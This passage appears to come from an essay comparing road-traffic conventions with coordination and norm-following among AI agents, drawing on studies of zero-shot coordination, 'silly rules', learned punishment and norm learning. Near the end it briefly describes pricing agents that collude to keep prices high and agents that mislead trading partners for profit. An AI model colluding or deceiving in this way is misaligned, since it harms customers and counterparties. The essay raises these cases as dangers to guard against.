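The high failure rate, however, was largely a result of the experiment's design. A car that always pulls right and a car that always pulls left will block the road every time, so the 77.5% mostly measures how consistently the models applied their training. The experiment also did not pair models trained on the same country's rules, which would have shown whether fine-tuning did any harm apart from the clash of customs. Hammond and colleagues call the experiment simple and say it may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control.

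On a real road, a car's software can easily use its map to identify the country it is in and follow that country's law on which way to pull over for an ambulance. Two AI purchasing agents from different companies that meet on a website, by contrast, may have no local law or custom to refer to.

Hammond and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems got better at communicating and at reasoning about others. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It tests language models on nine problems in which the agents have not agreed on a convention beforehand. In one, called Cat and Dog, a light that is on can stand for either animal, and either code earns the maximum 10 points if both players use it. The models tended to settle on one code arbitrarily and then did badly with partners that had settled on the other, as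 happened in one pairing of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2. The same kinds of failure appeared in a simplified version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. More capable models, and models that reasoned for longer, did not reliably coordinate better.

An agent can't work out by reasoning alone which of two equally good codes a stranger has picked. If two agents each pick at random, they misunderstand each other half the time, like drivers in a country with no rule about which side of the road to use. A capable agent could still notice that the code is arbitrary and choose a safer option where one exists, just as a driver who is unsure of the local custom can slow down and let others go first.

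Agents that want the same outcome and can talk beforehand have a better solution. One can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since none of them has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect the remaining problems to arise where agents must decide in a split second or where sending messages takes too many resources. Driving often requires split-second decisions, so it may make coordination look harder than it will be for agents that have time to exchange messages.

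### Rules that help nobody directly

An agent that joins an established community has to work out which of the things people do are rules. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules from "silly rules". Obeying an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits other people. Obeying a silly rule, such as a dress code, makes nobody else materially better off, although the rule may mean a great deal to the people who keep it.

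One example is an AI system that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. Ethnographers found that the men carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine of them. A system that optimized only for hunting would drop most of this work. However, when one man makes his arrows too long and uses bright feathers, the others mock him and leave him out of village life, which shows that using dark feathers is a rule and not just a habit.

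Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people judge whether their group still enforces the important ones. In their simulations, members of a group of 100 repeatedly meet in pairs, and a randomly drawn rule applies to each meeting. One member is the potential victim of a violation and the other is a bystander. The potential rule-breaker obeys the rule if the bystander punishes violations and breaks it otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the rule is obeyed and loses 1 if it is broken. Under a silly rule, she gains and loses nothing, but she still learns whether the bystander punishes violations.

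If a share θ of the members are punishers, an important meeting is worth this much to the victim on average:

θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1

So staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members punish, ignoring a small loss that punishers take to signal that they are punishers. Members don't know the share of punishers, θ, so they estimate it as α / (α + β), where α and β are running counts of punishers and non-punishers. Experienced members start with counts of 30 and 20, and members whose confidence has been shaken start with 1.2 and 0.8. Both start with an estimate of 60%, but seeing a non-punisher lowers the shaken members' estimate much more because their starting counts are smaller.

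| Non-punishers met in a row | Experienced member's estimate | Shaken member's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 59% | 40% |
| 3 | 57% | 24% |
| 11 | 49% | 9% |

One unlucky meeting could therefore persuade a shaken member to leave a group worth staying in, and members who leave don't come back. Silly rules let her risk less while she learns. If nine meetings in ten involve them, she makes nine observations that each risk almost nothing for every one in which she could lose a point. About 75% of the groups with this many silly rules survived the loss of confidence, keeping around half their members on average. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40% of members really were punishers, staying was no longer worthwhile, and groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was better for their members.

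The benefit of silly rules depends on the rules taking little effort to follow and on members still having something to learn about enforcement. Groups with many silly rules collapsed when members were already confident about enforcement and signalling took a lot of effort.

Even important traffic rules can resemble silly rules at moments when they protect nobody. A driver who waits at a red light on an empty street helps no other driver, but a pedestrian who sees her wait learns a little about whether drivers there stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether filling the roads with self-driving cars that ignore silly rules would make a community's norms less robust, and they leave the question open. Even obedient AVs might make it harder for pedestrians to judge whether human drivers will stop, because an AV waiting at the light shows only that its own software obeys signals.

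### Learning to punish

Those simulated members already knew the rules and how to punish. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that had to learn almost everything by trial and error. Eight agents at a time moved around a small grid, eating berries that came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every later berry it ate was worth only 1 point, so it had little chance of working out which berry had caused the drop.

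The agents could also fire a "punishing beam". The agent that fired it lost 20 points and the agent it hit lost 35. In one version of the game, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it looked a different colour to the others. An agent that punished one marked in this way received 35 points, a net gain of 15. In another version, a harmless berry was also taboo.

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, because punishment was much easier to learn from than poisoning. Each punishment took 35 points, as many as an agent lost to poisoning over about 12 berries. Traffic fines can work in the same way. Someone who speeds past a school will probably never hit a child, so without fines she would learn from experience that speeding is safe. Fines are much more common than crashes.

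Adding the pointless taboo made the agents even better at avoiding poison. They broke more rules early in training, which gave them more practice at punishing, and later they ate fewer forbidden berries even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. Some groups that had only the useful taboo went back to punishing agents that had done nothing wrong, while groups with both taboos did not.

The advantage in points was limited to the middle of training, when groups with the extra taboo earned more in total. This was partly because enforcement lowered the group's total, by 20 points for each correct punishment and 55 for each mistaken one. Köster and colleagues also supplied the rules, the colour change that exposed offenders, and the reward for punishing them. The experiment therefore shows how agents can learn to enforce rules they are given, but does not show where such rules would come from.

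### Telling a rule from a habit

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn a community's rules from its reactions. A newcomer model joined two others that shared their reasoning to answer difficult exam questions. The two followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others replied only "No response." Newcomers that followed it got more questions right, because they could see the others' reasoning. Similarly, a driver who hears a horn knows that someone objects but has to work out why.

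A record of the last ten debates wasn't enough for the newcomer to learn the rule, even with a frontier model such as Claude Sonnet. It did much better with a separate component that edited its messages to fit the community's examples, though the results varied widely across rules and models.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real rule best also tended to copy the most quirks. In one case the rule was to include a particular symbol, but the component's written account of the rule also listed a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish" as requirements. Components designed to attend to punishment copied somewhat fewer quirks, but they still copied some.

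The researchers limited answers to 200 words and introduced habits that used up that space, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The models mostly kept the habits and ran out of room, whereas children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. With the strongest model in the editing component, accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half.

The study covers a single newcomer, a settled community and one set of exam questions, and many real communities would explain the rule. Still, the weakness matters for driving, where imitation learning copies habits regardless of whether anyone would object if a driver didn't follow them. Wynn and colleagues suggest that agents need to work out whether the community would still have punished a message if one feature had been different. An AV company could apply the same test to recorded driving, for instance by checking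 whether other drivers brake or sound their horns when someone doesn't follow a local habit.

An agent that could identify every enforced rule would still need to know how much each one mattered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system which treats all enforced rules as equally important will compromise on all of them equally when it can't obey them all. How often a rule is enforced is a poor guide to its importance. If a city issued thousands of parking tickets a year and a few dozen citations for passing school buses, an agent that ranked rules by the number of penalties would put parking first. The size of the penalty can also mislead, since Austin's school-bus citations were only $300 each.

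### How far the comparison goes

The strongest parallel between driving and other work for AI agents is that a skilled agent can still work badly with others. Dafoe and colleagues mention self-driving cars that did well among other AVs but struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at a junction. The agents that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained in separate groups had the same trouble with agents from other groups. A company that tests its negotiating agent only against copies of that agent could easily miss this problem. Hammond and colleagues say that developers still test AI systems in isolation, and recommend evaluating how the systems behave together.

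Driving also shows how much shared rules depend on equipment and institutions. Indicators and brake lights signal what a driver is about to do, and number plates let others find her afterwards. Britain has required driving tests since the 1930s, first for drivers of public service vehicles and then for others, and its courts can disqualify repeat offenders, as Tennant and colleagues describe. After a crash that causes harm, drivers must exchange details or inform the police. In Köster's experiment, the colour change partly served the same purpose by showing everyone whom to punish.

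Agents on the open internet often have nothing comparable. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes independent agents that post content and negotiate transactions without a shared protocol, shared norms or a way to resolve disputes, and argues that they don't form a society. Disqualifying such an agent would achieve little if its owner could start another copy under a new name, whereas a banned driver can't easily return under a new identity.

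Self-interest also gives other AI agents less reason to follow rules than it gives drivers. Someone who drives on the wrong side of the road risks her own life, but an agent that misleads a trading partner may make money. Rules against misleading others need enforcement, as speed limits do, and fraud may be harder to detect than speeding. A common message format is more like the rule about which side to drive on, because an agent that ignores it can't do business.

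Cooperation among agents isn't always desirable. Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as a danger in its own right, because sellers' agents that learn to keep prices high together are cooperating at their customers' expense. On the road, almost everyone gains when drivers coordinate, although drivers' conventions can also burden people outside the car, as the history of jaywalking shows. An agent that learned from driving to always fit in with others would be a poor choice for setting prices.

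Safety is harder to measure for other AI agents than for cars. Cars crash in public, and researchers can calculate crashes per mile. Negotiation has no obvious equivalent of a mile, and a customer who gets a bad deal may never find out. A flaw in code that an agent wrote might go unnoticed for years. Physical limits also restrict how much harm a car can do before someone intervenes, because it can be in only one place at a time and has a top speed.

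Even road rules are incomplete, though, and Britain had motor traffic for decades before its first Highway Code. A machine-learning researcher told Tennant and colleagues that driving had turned out to be hard even though the rules fit in a short booklet, which doesn't cover someone crossing the street on a skateboard. Drivers fill such gaps with common sense, and courts settle some of the disputes that follow. Designers who copied only the written rules of the road for AI agents would leave out much of what makes those rules work.

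Dafoe and colleagues want work on cooperation to start early, before AI systems lock in poor conventions. Sweden's experience supports this view, since changing sides of the road became far more expensive while the country waited. But a company can update every copy of its agent overnight, with no road signs to move and no old reflexes to overcome. If the main companies could agree on a date for the switch, as Sweden's government did, they might replace a bad convention among agents far more cheaply than a country can change how people drive.
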